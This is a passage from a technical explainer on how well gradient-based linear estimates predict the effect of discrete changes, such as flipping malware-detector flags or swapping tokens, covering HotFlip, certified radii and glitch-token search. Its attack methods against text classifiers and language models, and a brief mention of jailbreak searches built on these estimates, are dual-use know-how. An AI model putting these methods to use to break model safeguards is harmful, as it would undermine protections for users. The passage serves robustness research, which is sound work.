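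Averaging the slope of the sigmoid score at the five points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 0.980, close to the true 0.987. For $1 - e^{-20t}$, the same five points give 0.075 instead of 1, because nearly all the rise happens before $t = 0.2$. Wu and colleagues increase the number of points until the attack's performance is stable, since non-linear functions need more of them.

For a single flag, averaging the slopes is a roundabout way to compute $f(1) - f(0)$, which we can get exactly by running the model twice. Gradients are attractive because one backward run gives the slopes for every feature, whereas exact differences need a separate run for each flip. Liu and colleagues first use ordinary gradients to choose a limited number of candidate links, then average the slopes only for those. They acknowledge that the first step still contains the original error. That step could miss a link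 whose effect resembles the sigmoid score, because its slope at 0 is so small.

### The valid outputs don't determine the slope

A flag can only be 0 or 1, so a function defined only on valid inputs has no gradient in the ordinary sense, as *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) notes. Software computes the gradient from the network's formula, and many formulas agree at 0 and 1 but have different slopes there.

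To prove this, take any differentiable score $f(t)$ and any number $c$, and define

$$g(t) = f(t) + c\,t(1-t).$$

The added term is zero at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so $f$ and $g$ give the same score to every valid input. Its derivative is $c(1 - 2t)$, which is $c$ at 0 and $-c$ at 1. The slope at 0 shifts by $c$, so we can give it any value by choosing $c$.

For the sigmoid score, setting $c = 0.920$ makes the slope at 0 equal to the true effect of 0.987, but it also changes the slope at 1 from 0.066 to −0.854, which has the wrong sign. With $c = -1$, the slope at 0 is −0.934, as if adding the flag made the app look *less* like malware. Changing $c$ doesn't change the detector's answer for any app.

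With many flags, we can add a term $c_i x_i(1 - x_i)$ for each one. This shifts every entry of the gradient independently, so we can turn the gradient into any vector. The margin at a valid input doesn't change, so we can make the first-order radius of a correctly classified app any positive number, or infinite, without changing any predictions.

Requiring the formula to be very smooth doesn't help, since $t(1-t)$ is a polynomial. *Perturbative estimation of stochastic gradients* (2019) states that a discrete function has a unique analytic extension (one that equals its own Taylor series near each point) only if the domain contains an accumulation point, which is a point with other valid points arbitrarily close to it. The set of values a flag can take has no such point.

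A trained network is of course one particular formula, so its gradient is a definite number. But if all the training inputs are 0s and 1s, the training loss depends only on the outputs there. The values in between are a by-product of the architecture and of how training happened to go. All of these formulas return the flag unchanged:

| Formula | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 |
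|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2t − t² | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(2t − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

### When the derivative is exact

The ambiguity disappears if we require the score to be linear in each feature separately, meaning that it follows a straight line when we vary one feature and hold the others fixed. The product $x_1x_2$ meets this requirement, but $x_1^2$ and $t(1-t)$ don't.

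Ressel (2021), in *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions*, sets out the relevant facts. Every function of $d$ flags has exactly one extension of this kind, its multilinear extension. For two flags it is

$$\tilde f(x_1,x_2) = f(0,0)(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + f(1,0)\,x_1(1-x_2) + f(0,1)(1-x_1)\,x_2 + f(1,1)\,x_1x_2.$$

At each valid input, one of the four products is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula returns the right score. Between valid inputs, it gives the average score we would get if each flag were present independently with probability $x_i$.

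The derivative with respect to $x_1$ at $x_2 = 0$ is $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$, the exact effect of flipping the first flag from 0 to 1. The same holds for any number of flags. If the flag is already 1, the effect of flipping it is the derivative multiplied by −1. *Computing High-Degree Polynomial Gradients in Memory* (2024) calls the signed net change from a flip the "pseudo derivative" to distinguish it from the ordinary derivative.

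Uniqueness also holds when the features are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which is how *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) states the theorem. A flip is then a step of 2, so its effect is twice the size of the derivative.

For the sigmoid detector, the multilinear extension is the straight line $0.007 + 0.987t$. Its slope correctly gives the change in score from the flip, but we had to know both scores to draw the line. With 1,000 flags, the general formula has $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) terms. The exception is therefore mostly useful when a model has this form by construction, as a linear classifier does. A network that applies a ReLU or a sigmoid to a weighted sum of flags generally doesn't have this form.

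### Several flips can interact

Knowing the exact effect of every single flip still isn't enough to predict what two flips do together. Take the margin

$$m(x_1,x_2) = 0.5 - x_1x_2$$

at $(0,0)$. It is linear in each flag separately, and both partial derivatives are 0. They are right, since neither flip changes anything by itself. The first-order radius is infinite, yet flipping both flags lowers the margin to −0.5 and changes the prediction. A malware detector could easily behave like this if reading text messages and connecting to the internet are each harmless but suspicious together.

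The size of the interaction between two flags is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

which is zero exactly when the two effects add up. For the product $x_1x_2$ it is 1. Ressel shows that it equals a second derivative of the multilinear extension, taken once with respect to each flag, and that larger groups of flags correspond to higher derivatives in the same way.

One of his examples has three flags, and its value is the number of flags present or 1, whichever is larger. The multilinear extension is

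$$1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3.$$

Starting from no flags, any single flip leaves the value at 1, and any two flips raise it to 2. Adding the three pairwise interactions to the starting value gives 4 for all three flips, but the true value is 3, so the three-way interaction term is −1. In the worst case, smaller groups of flips give no information about the effect of the full set. For example, if a score is the product of five flags that all start at 0, flipping up to four of them leaves the score at 0, and flipping all five raises it to 1.

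Interactions between features also limit how much computation we can save by averaging the slopes of many features at once. Wu and colleagues describe gradually moving all the features together towards all zeros or all ones. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, moving both features together to 0 gives each an average slope of 1/2, although setting either one alone to 0 lowers the product by 1. Liu and colleagues accept a similar error by processing candidate links in batches. In a two-layer graph network, changing one link alters the gradient of another if they share a node. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter little because a batch drawn from so many possible links will rarely contain two that share a node.

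An attacker who recomputes the gradient after each flip before choosing the next can account for some interactions between flags. But at $(0,0)$ in the two-flag example, the gradient gives no reason to flip either flag first.

### What a curvature bound allows at a step of 1

By the second-order bound, the linearisation error at distance $r$ is at most $\tfrac{K}{2}r^2$. In the earlier example the margin was 2, the gradient norm 4 and the curvature bound $K = 8$. Suppose that the gradient belongs entirely to one flag and that flipping it lowers the margin at first. The possible drops are:

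| Step | Drop predicted by the slope | Largest error | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0396 to 0.0404 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 |

At a step of 0.1, the linear prediction is within 10% of the truth. At a step of 1, the only step a flag can take, the margin could be as high as 2 or as low as −6. The earlier margins $2 - 4t + 4t^2$ and $2 - 4t - 4t^2$ reach these values at $t = 1$.

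The bounds for the two one-flag scores are similarly loose. The second derivative of the sigmoid score reaches about 9.6, so the formula allows an error of up to 4.8 in a score that stays between 0 and 1. For $1 - e^{-20t}$, the second derivative is −400 at 0, and the allowed error is 200. For several flips, the squared L2 length of the change equals the number of flips, so the largest error the formula allows grows in proportion to that number.

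Curvature can make a gradient estimate wrong even for a single bit flip. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that corrects for such errors when sampling from a probability distribution over binary inputs. The method flips one bit at a time, using the gradient to estimate which flips are promising. It then runs the real function on the chosen input and accepts or rejects the flip using a rule that corrects for the estimation error. This keeps the sampling valid even when the gradient is misleading, though it may become slow.

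Grathwohl and colleagues prove that if $K$ bounds the curvature of the log-probability, their sampler is at least $e^{-K/2}$ times as efficient per step as one that uses the exact effects of all flips. Efficiency here means the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the sampler's state stops depending on its starting point. For a simple model of interacting magnets on a grid, $K$ is at most 0.8, so the sampler is at least 67% as efficient as the exact one. With $K = 8$, the guarantee would be only 1.8%. They also note that several continuous functions can describe the same discrete distribution, and their theorem gives the strongest guarantee for the one with the least curvature.

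The guarantee is too pessimistic in the magnet model. The log-probability contains only products of *different* bits, so it is linear in each bit, and the gradient gives the exact effect of flipping any one bit. The curvature bound is nonzero because it also covers directions in which several bits change at once.

Some direct evidence suggests that the error grows with the size of a discrete jump. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) studies networks in which each neuron is a mixture of 16 logic gates during training and must become a single gate afterwards. Within a typical neuron, the distance to a gate had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error of the first-order estimate. Adding second-order terms made the typical error much smaller, but the correlation was still 0.80.

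Choosing the gate with the best first-order prediction could also select one far away, where the prediction was least reliable. Ranking flips by their gradients carries a similar risk, even though all flips have the same length. A feature that behaves like $1 - e^{-20t}$ can rank first because its initial slope exaggerates the effect of the full flip.

### Radii below 1 are empty

A flip moves an app by at least 1 in any of the usual norms, so a ball with a radius below 1 around the app contains no other valid input. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out that no adversarial example can exist within such a radius when features are categorical and distance is measured in L0.

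So a certified L2 radius of 0.99 is valid for every classifier on binary inputs. For example, a classifier that predicts malware whenever the number of flags is odd changes its prediction whenever any one flag is flipped, but it still has a valid certificate of 0.99 at every input. For one-hot vectors, every swap has an L2 length of at least $\sqrt{2}$, so any certified radius below $\sqrt{2}$ is also valid for every classifier.

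Stored images also have radii too small to contain any other image, since an L-infinity limit below 1/255 allows no pixel to change. This hardly matters in practice, because the usual limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each colour channel of each pixel.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, provide real numbers for a detector of automated Twitter accounts. It sorts numerical features, such as the age of the account, into 20 ranges and represents each range as a one-hot vector. The smallest change moves one feature into a neighbouring range. The detector is linear, so its distance to the boundary in continuous space is exact:

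| Norm | Average continuous distance | Length of one valid change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.18 | 2 |
| L2 | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| L-infinity | 0.059 | 1 |

An L2 radius of 0.52 guarantees only that an attacker has to change something. An L1 radius of 2.18 is a little more useful, because it rules out any attack that makes only one change. Kulynych and colleagues searched through valid accounts and found that an attacker needed 2.2 changes on average. For some accounts, the true L1 distance was up to 26 times the continuous distance.

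They call the continuous measure overly pessimistic. This is right for a linear detector, because limiting the attacker to valid inputs can only increase the distance. For a non-linear model, they warn that dividing by the gradient norm can overestimate even the continuous distance. For example, the sigmoid detector has a first-order radius of 7.4 flips but a true distance of one flip.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with at least two possible answers is robust at *every* input when the radius is 1 or more. If two inputs get different predictions and we turn one into the other one feature at a time, the prediction has to change at some step. The input just before that step is one change away from a different answer. A certificate for one particular app, the kind defined here, can still be correct. Their conclusion that robustness can't be certified follows only if a certificate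 has to cover every possible input.

### Flipping the flag and running the model again

The simplest way to find the effect of a flip is to make it. A finite difference with a step of 1 is

$$\frac{f(\text{flag} = 1) - f(\text{flag} = 0)}{1},$$

and both inputs are valid if the domain allows the change. There is no truncation error, because we want the change over the whole step and not a slope. Rounding matters little, because we aren't dividing by a tiny number. A central difference doesn't work here. At $t = 0$ it would need the score at $t = -1$, and for the sigmoid score it would give 0.497 instead of 0.987.

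*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses such flips to train networks on binary inputs. The inputs start as real numbers, so the encoding has to make one flip correspond to a small change. The paper uses a thermometer code, in which each bit records whether the number exceeds one of a series of increasing thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the number 0.5 becomes 1100 and 0.7 becomes 1110, which differ by one flip. But flipping the first bit of 1100 gives 0100, which doesn't encode any number. Testing that flip would still give an arithmetically exact result, but for an impossible input.

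For 1,000 independent flags, we can test each flip on its own with 1,000 runs, plus one for the original input. If the prediction never changes, we have proved that no single flip changes it. Testing alone can't provide this kind of certificate in a continuous space.

Kuleshov and colleagues build their attack from the same test. The attack runs the model on every valid one-symbol change, keeps the best few results and repeats. In their gene-classification task, a sequence has at most 400 letters, or about 133 groups of three, each with up to six replacements, so one round from a single sequence needs at most about 800 runs. They write that gradient-based methods no longer apply to discrete inputs, which is too strong, since HotFlip uses gradients to rank replacements.

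Because flips interact, a proof for several flips by testing alone has to cover every combination. The number of ways to choose $k$ flags out of $d$ is $\binom{d}{k}$. For 1,000 flags and a computer that tests a million inputs per second:

| Flips | Sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 166 million | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 41 billion | 11.5 hours |
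| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 95 days |

These times are for one app. With the 545,333 flags of the original DREBIN data, checking all pairs would take about 41 hours and checking all triples about 860 years. Restricting the attacker to adding flags barely shortens the search, because an average app has only about 48 flags set to 1.

The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the table counts sets, not sequences. Counting sequences would make the last row 120 times larger. It inflates the total far more in an example from Kulynych and colleagues, where an attacker can raise or lower two features of an account by up to 30 steps each. They bound the number of accounts to search by $4^{30}$, which would take 36 years at a nanosecond each. But each feature has at most 61 possible values, so there are at most 3,721 different accounts. With 1,000 separate flags, ignoring order still leaves 8.25 trillion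 sets of five flips. A proof must either test them all or use some property of the model that rules out many sets at once.

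## How accurate is the linear estimate for swapping one word or token?

A sentence of five tokens, with a vocabulary of 10,000, has 49,995 possible single-token swaps. Finding their true effects takes one run of the model per swap, while HotFlip estimates all of them from one forward pass and one backward pass. The estimate for a given swap can be accurate to within a few per cent or have the wrong sign, depending on how far apart the two tokens' embeddings are and how sharply the loss curves between them.

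### From embeddings to an estimate

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token at some position, $e_b$ the embedding of its replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The swap moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so the local linearisation predicts

$$\ell(b) - \ell(a) \approx g^\top(e_b - e_a).$$

The formula works equally well for a margin or any other number the model computes.

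Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, so the predicted change is the partial derivative for the new token minus the one for the old token, $\partial\ell/\partial x_b - \partial\ell/\partial x_a$. Since a one-hot vector selects a row of the embedding table, the chain rule gives $\partial\ell/\partial x_b = g^\top e_b$. The one-hot and embedding versions therefore always produce the same number, although some papers treat them as separate methods.

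At a given position, the current token's term $g^\top e_a$ is the same for every replacement, so it doesn't affect their order. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) leaves it out for this reason. But the term matters when we compare swaps at different positions. Suppose $g^\top e$ is 5 for the current token at the first position and 6 for its best replacement, while at the second position the values are 0 and 3. The estimated changes are 1 and 3, so the second swap is better, but ranking by the replacements' values alone would put the first swap on top.

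HotFlip mainly attacks models that read text one character at a time, where it also estimates the effect of insertions and deletions. Inserting an "s" to turn "hip" into "ship" shifts every later letter, so HotFlip treats the insertion as four swaps (h to s, i to h, p to i, and a blank to p) and adds up their estimates. This sum ignores any interaction between the swaps. Longer edits also tend to get larger totals, so HotFlip divides each total by the L2 length of the edit, here $\sqrt{8}$.

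### The error can grow with the square of the distance

If the curvature of the loss is at most $K$ everywhere on the straight line between the two embeddings, Taylor's theorem limits the linearisation error:

$$\left|\ell(b) - \ell(a) - g^\top(e_b - e_a)\right| \le \frac{K}{2}\|e_b - e_a\|_2^2.$$

The points between the two ends are mixtures of tokens, which no text can contain, but the theorem still applies.

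Take embeddings with only two numbers, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and $K = 4$, and put the current token at the origin. An attacker who wants to raise the loss can choose between three replacements:

| Embedding of the new token | Distance | Estimated change | Largest error | Possible true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| (0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 to 1.875 |
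| (3, −2) | 3.61 | 8 | 26 | −18 to 34 |

The token at $(3, -2)$ has by far the highest estimate, so it ranks first, but it's also the one whose true effect is least certain. The attacker could pick it and lower the loss. Both ends of its range are possible under the stated conditions. If the true change is $2x - y + 2(x^2+y^2)$, the curvature is exactly 4 and the swap raises the loss by 34. With a minus sign before the last term, the swap lowers it by 18. (The usual cross-entropy loss can't go below zero, so if it starts at 0.7 it can fall by at most 0.7.)

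In any fixed direction, the estimate grows in proportion to the distance $r$, while the largest possible error grows with $r^2$. The guaranteed increase is therefore at most $\|g\|r - \tfrac{K}{2}r^2$. This peaks at $r = \|g\|/K$, which is 0.56 in the example, and drops to zero at twice that distance. The token at $(0.5, -0.25)$ is at this peak, so no token can have a guaranteed increase above its 0.625. Ranking by guaranteed increase would put it first and $(3, -2)$ last. Attackers usually can't compute that ranking because they don't know $K$.

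The one-hot version gives the same estimates but a less informative error limit. Every swap has length $\sqrt{2}$ in one-hot coordinates, so the limit is the same for replacing "good" with "great" as for replacing "good" with "carburettor". Distances between embeddings vary, so they can distinguish a short swap from a long one.

### Even the nearest token can be far away

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts its certificates in perspective by measuring the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The certificates cover attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the processing of another, and hold for every change to the embeddings up to a given L-infinity size. That size is typically 0.001 or 0.002. The two closest embeddings in the vocabulary are 0.030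 apart, which is 15 to 30 times as far.

So a ball of radius 0.002 around a sentence contains no other sentence, just as an L2 ball of radius 0.99 around an app contains no other app. Zhang and colleagues say their radii are meant for continuous changes, such as those made by an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly, not for word substitutions. A certificate for word substitutions has to cover the embeddings of all the allowed words.

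A comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that such a small ball may reveal little. With a radius of 0.002, two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) passed every test, so the certificates did not distinguish them. The researchers then replaced the ball with a region built from five paraphrases of a sentence, and did this for three sets of paraphrases. One head provably kept its main focus on the same token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set, while the other did so in 0% to 57%.

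Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues' method linearises the earlier layers and adds an allowance for the linearisation error. In practice the allowance comes from sampled errors multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their results sound, and an attack found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled maximum can fall below the true maximum, as in CLEVER. The allowance also doesn't carry over to swaps, because the limit on the error grows with the square of the distance. Going from a distance of 0.002 to 0.030 multiplies the distance by 15 and the limit by 225.

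A swap that looks small on the page can cause a large change inside the model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the closest words in the model's internal representation became "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". In several of their examples, the original word was no longer among the nearest neighbours.

### Estimated and true changes compared

Papers that use the estimate rarely print it next to the true change. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, do so in an appendix. Their aim is to protect personal text from being used as training data. They replace one word in each text so that the loss becomes very low and a model has little left to learn from it, and they use the linear estimate to choose the word. For an LSTM, an older type of text network, trained on film reviews, they report these results:

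| State of the network | Loss before | Loss after | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained on texts with label hints | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained on texts with label hints | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

A label hint is a symbol that gives away the right answer. The linear estimate has the correct sign in all three rows, but its size is too small by factors of about 25, 300 and 11. Li and colleagues say the sign was always correct in their experiments.

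Some of that gap may arise because the formula for the estimate uses $g^\top e_b$ without subtracting $g^\top e_a$, so the result isn't quite a predicted change. The softmax can't explain the gap, because cross-entropy curves upwards as a function of the scores, which makes a linear estimate overstate a fall in the loss, not understate it. A more likely cause is that some part of the network responds like the sigmoid detector, whose response is nearly flat at first and steep halfway through the change. Three comparisons on one small network are too few to judge how common such large errors are.

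The linear estimate did much better in a test that changed a token's internal state gradually. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measures how much each token in a written-out solution to a school maths problem contributes to the answer. The paper includes a check on eight solutions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. This check shrinks one token's internal vector at one layer by a chosen fraction and compares the fall in the answer's log-probability with the linear prediction. The median fall stayed within about 10% of the prediction.

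This was an easier test than a swap because the internal vector can shrink by 1% or 50% and isn't replaced by another token's vector. The figure is a median over the quarter of cases with the largest effects, so individual predictions could have been much worse. Still, the result suggests that the poor results for swaps are not simply due to language models being too irregular for a linear estimate.

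### Why a poor estimate can still give a useful ranking

An attacker only needs the linear estimate to rank a good swap near the top, so the estimated change in loss can be inaccurate. If every estimate were 25 times too small, the ranking would still be perfect.

A confident classifier produces this harmless kind of error. With two classes and a margin $m$ for the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its slope at $m = 5$ is −0.0067. A swap that lowers the margin from 5 to −5 raises the loss by 5, but even if the margin itself is linear, the linear estimate is 0.067, about 75 times too small. The same factor of 0.0067 scales the estimate for every swap, so the swaps are still ranked by their estimated effects on the margin.

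Errors that differ from token to token do change the order. The best defence is to run the model on several of the highest-ranked tokens and keep the one that really works best. Suppose that 1% of all tokens would work at a position, and that the ranking raises this share to 10% among the top 50. If we treat the tokens as independent, the chances of finding at least one that works are:

| Tokens tested | Chance of success |
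|---|---|
| 1 from the top of the ranking | 10% |
| 10 from the top of the ranking | 65% |
| 50 from the top of the ranking | 99.5% |
| 50 chosen at random | 39% |

So a ranking can still be very useful when it is wrong about nine of its top ten tokens, as long as the attacker tests more than one of them.

Wallace and colleagues use the linear estimate to attack commercial translation systems. They train copies of the systems, search the copies for harmful swaps, and try those swaps on the originals. Because the linear approximation is "imperfect", they run the model on each of the 50 highest-ranked tokens at each position, and report that testing at least 10 is critical for strong results. For a five-token sentence, this takes 250 runs instead of the 49,995 needed to test every single-token swap. In April 2020, one of their attacks changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "102°F", and Google's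 German translation then gave the temperature as 22°C. Attacks that search for text to make a chatbot break its safety rules often combine the same linear estimate with exact tests of a shortlist.

Exact tests remove bad tokens from the shortlist, but they can't recover a good token that ranked too low to be included. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) provide some evidence in *ADAPT* on how often this happens. They searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and checked whether the estimate predicts which swaps help. For 50 features, they took texts from earlier searches and tried new swaps. Half of the new tokens came from the 1,024 highest-ranked, and half were tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that point in the text.

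Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The estimate was therefore better at finding the few very good swaps than at separating helpful swaps from harmful ones. In the second group of tokens, many helpful swaps had middling ranks, and some were near the very bottom, where most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting.

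Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. The even spread in the first group is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all of the 1,024 tokens were already in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better ranks did contain more of the helpful swaps. They don't report a correlation between estimated and true changes, which would have been the most direct measure of accuracy.

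They also compared complete search methods on 486 features. On 56% of them, a search guided by the estimate beat a gradient-free search, which only adds tokens the model considers likely. Their own method, which uses both kinds of swap, beat the gradient-guided search on 70%. It also differs in other ways, such as how it chooses its starting texts, so not all of this gain comes from combining the two kinds of swap.

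Recomputing the gradient after each swap also helps, because the next estimate then starts from the current text. HotFlip does this while tracking several partly changed texts at once. Against a news article classifier, it found changes that caused a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. Tracking only one text at a time worked less well. For adversarial training, where speed matters more, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient and made all the highest-ranked changes at once. After this training, the full attack still succeeded against 69% of texts, down from 98%. They attribute the remaining weakness mainly to training with a weaker attack than the one used in the test.

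None of this turns the estimate into a bound, since 250 failed tests still leave 49,745 swaps untested.

### Searching only among nearby tokens

Since the error can grow with the square of the distance, one remedy is to consider only swaps to nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this remedy to search for glitch tokens, which a language model handles so badly that it often can't even repeat them. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier gradient-based searches were inaccurate because they considered distant tokens, and that those searches compensated by testing many candidates.

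Their method looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It measures this by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens. The search goes as follows:

1. Ask the model to repeat a starting token, and compute the entropy of its prediction and the gradient of that entropy.
2. Find the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are nearest.
3. Estimate the entropy of each with the linear formula.
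4. Compute the true entropy of the eight with the highest estimates, and check whether they are glitch tokens.
5. Continue from the one with the highest true entropy.

On average across ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens the new method selected were real glitch tokens. The better of two older methods, which looks for unusual embeddings, found 554. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method found fewer than the older one in the first 1,000 tokens (568 against 664), but more in the first 2,000 (1,164 against 935).

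Wu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The method found far fewer glitch tokens when it wasn't restricted to nearby tokens, and larger neighbourhoods generally lowered the number found in the first 1,000. Changing how many tokens it tested exactly in each round made little difference, and it still worked when it tested only one. They attribute all of these results to the linear estimate being accurate at short distances.

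Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space, as Wu and colleagues mention when they describe earlier work. Once the search has reached a cluster, most of the neighbours are glitch tokens, and picking any of them would work. That would also explain why testing a single token is enough and why larger neighbourhoods do worse. To separate the two explanations, one could choose eight of the 32 neighbours at random and see how much worse the results get, or compare the estimated entropies with the true ones, but the paper reports neither test.

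If a token is in a sparse part of the embedding space, even its 32 nearest tokens could all be too far away for the linear estimate to be accurate. Rules that keep the meaning similar have the same limitation. HotFlip's version for whole words requires a cosine similarity above 0.8, which limits the angle between two embeddings but not the distance between them. Two embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 are still 0.63 apart, and embeddings of different lengths can be farther apart.

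### Finite differences between neighbouring tokens

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still estimate them with finite differences, but the only points available for testing are other tokens. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, built an attack from this idea. For each sampled neighbour $k$ of the current token $t$, the attack runs the model with $k$ in place of $t$ and divides the change in the attacker's score by the distance between the two embeddings:

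$$s_k = \frac{f(e_k) - f(e_t)}{\|e_k - e_t\|}.$$

It multiplies each slope by the unit vector pointing towards that neighbour, averages the results, moves the embedding in the resulting direction, and picks the token with the most similar embedding. (The attacker doesn't know the model's own embeddings, so the attack uses a public set of word embeddings instead.)

Suppose the current token is at the origin, and swapping it for the neighbours at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ changes the score by 2 and −1, respectively. The average is $(1, -0.5)$, which points in the same direction as the gradient $(2, -1)$ from the earlier example. With the first neighbour alone, the direction would be $(1, 0)$ regardless of the gradient's second component.

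As with flipping a flag, each difference is exact for the neighbour tested. The attack relies on the linear assumption only when it uses these differences to choose a token it hasn't tested. If one of the sampled neighbours changes the prediction, the attack stops without using the estimated direction.

Berger and colleagues compared this attack with others on an existing BERT language model trained to classify film reviews. Under the strict rules, the attacks could replace a word only with one that had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the whole sentence had to stay similar to the original. Without these rules, they could use any of the 50 nearest words.

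| Attack | Success, strict rules | Model runs | Success, no rules | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 20.4% | 33 | 97.9% | 119 |
| Greedy search with exact tests | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 |
| One random neighbour per word | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 |
| Random neighbours until one works | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 |
| Closest neighbour | 11.1% | 5 | 55.5% | 13 |

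Under the strict rules, words had on average only 0.72 neighbours similar enough to replace them, and words with at least one such neighbour had 2.63 on average. The attack could test every allowed replacement, so its success rate is weak evidence of the quality of its estimated gradient. Two or three neighbours are also too few to determine a gradient with hundreds of components. Berger and colleagues conclude that the rules are too strict and the benchmark tasks too easy for meaningful comparisons between search methods.

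Without the rules, finite differences needed about a ninth as many runs as greedy search and did nearly as well. Trying random neighbours until one worked did slightly better, with only 16 runs, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 17.8% for finite differences. It could also change the same word several times, which the other attacks weren't allowed to do.

In both settings, always choosing the farthest neighbour worked better than always choosing the closest. A linear estimate is likely to be most accurate for the closest neighbour, but that swap also tends to change the model's output least.

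## Can a continuous stand-in for discrete inputs repair the estimate?

A continuous relaxation lets a position in a text hold a mixture of tokens, such as 90% "good" and 10% "bad", which makes small steps possible. But real texts, which have one whole token at each position, are still as far apart as before, and an estimate made with mixtures has to hold for them. Relaxations have worked well for finding attacks but much less well for showing that none exists.

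### Mixing tokens with a softmax

A language model can process a weighted average of embeddings as easily as a single one. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use this to attack text classifiers. At each position, every token $j$ in the vocabulary has an adjustable number $\ell_j$, its logit. A softmax turns the logits into weights $\pi_j$, and the model receives the mixture $\bar e$:

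$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp(\ell_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)}, \qquad \bar e = \sum_j \pi_j e_j.$$

No finite logit gives a token a weight of exactly 1, so a mixture can only approach a real token. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and every other logit at zero, the weights are:

| Logit of the real token | Its weight | Weight of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 0.991 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
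| 20 | 0.99994 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 30 | nearly 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The derivative of the mixture with respect to one logit is $\pi_j(e_j - \bar e)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \ell_j} = \pi_j\, g^\top(e_j - \bar e),$$

where $\ell$ without a subscript is the loss. Close to a real token $a$, $\bar e$ is almost $e_a$, so this is HotFlip's estimate for swapping $a$ for $j$, multiplied by the tiny weight $\pi_j$. When all the other tokens have the same weight, the relaxation ranks the swaps just as HotFlip does.

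The tiny factor makes a first-order radius measured in logits far too large. Suppose the margin is 2 at a real token with logit 20, and falls linearly by 4 as another token replaces it. When the new token's logit has risen from 0 to 20, the two tokens have equal weights and the prediction changes. But the margin's initial slope with respect to that logit is only $-4 \times 2\times10^{-9}$, so the first-order radius is about 240 million.

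### Measuring one model's movement against another's

A radius in logits would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate. In their June 2026 preprint, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead measure changes with a second language model, the proxy model. It maps each sentence to a vector of length 1, and sentences with similar meanings should have nearby vectors. The attacker rewords a sentence to fool a classifier, the target model, while keeping the distance between the original and reworded sentences' vectors within a budget $\eta$. A distance of 0.25 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.97.

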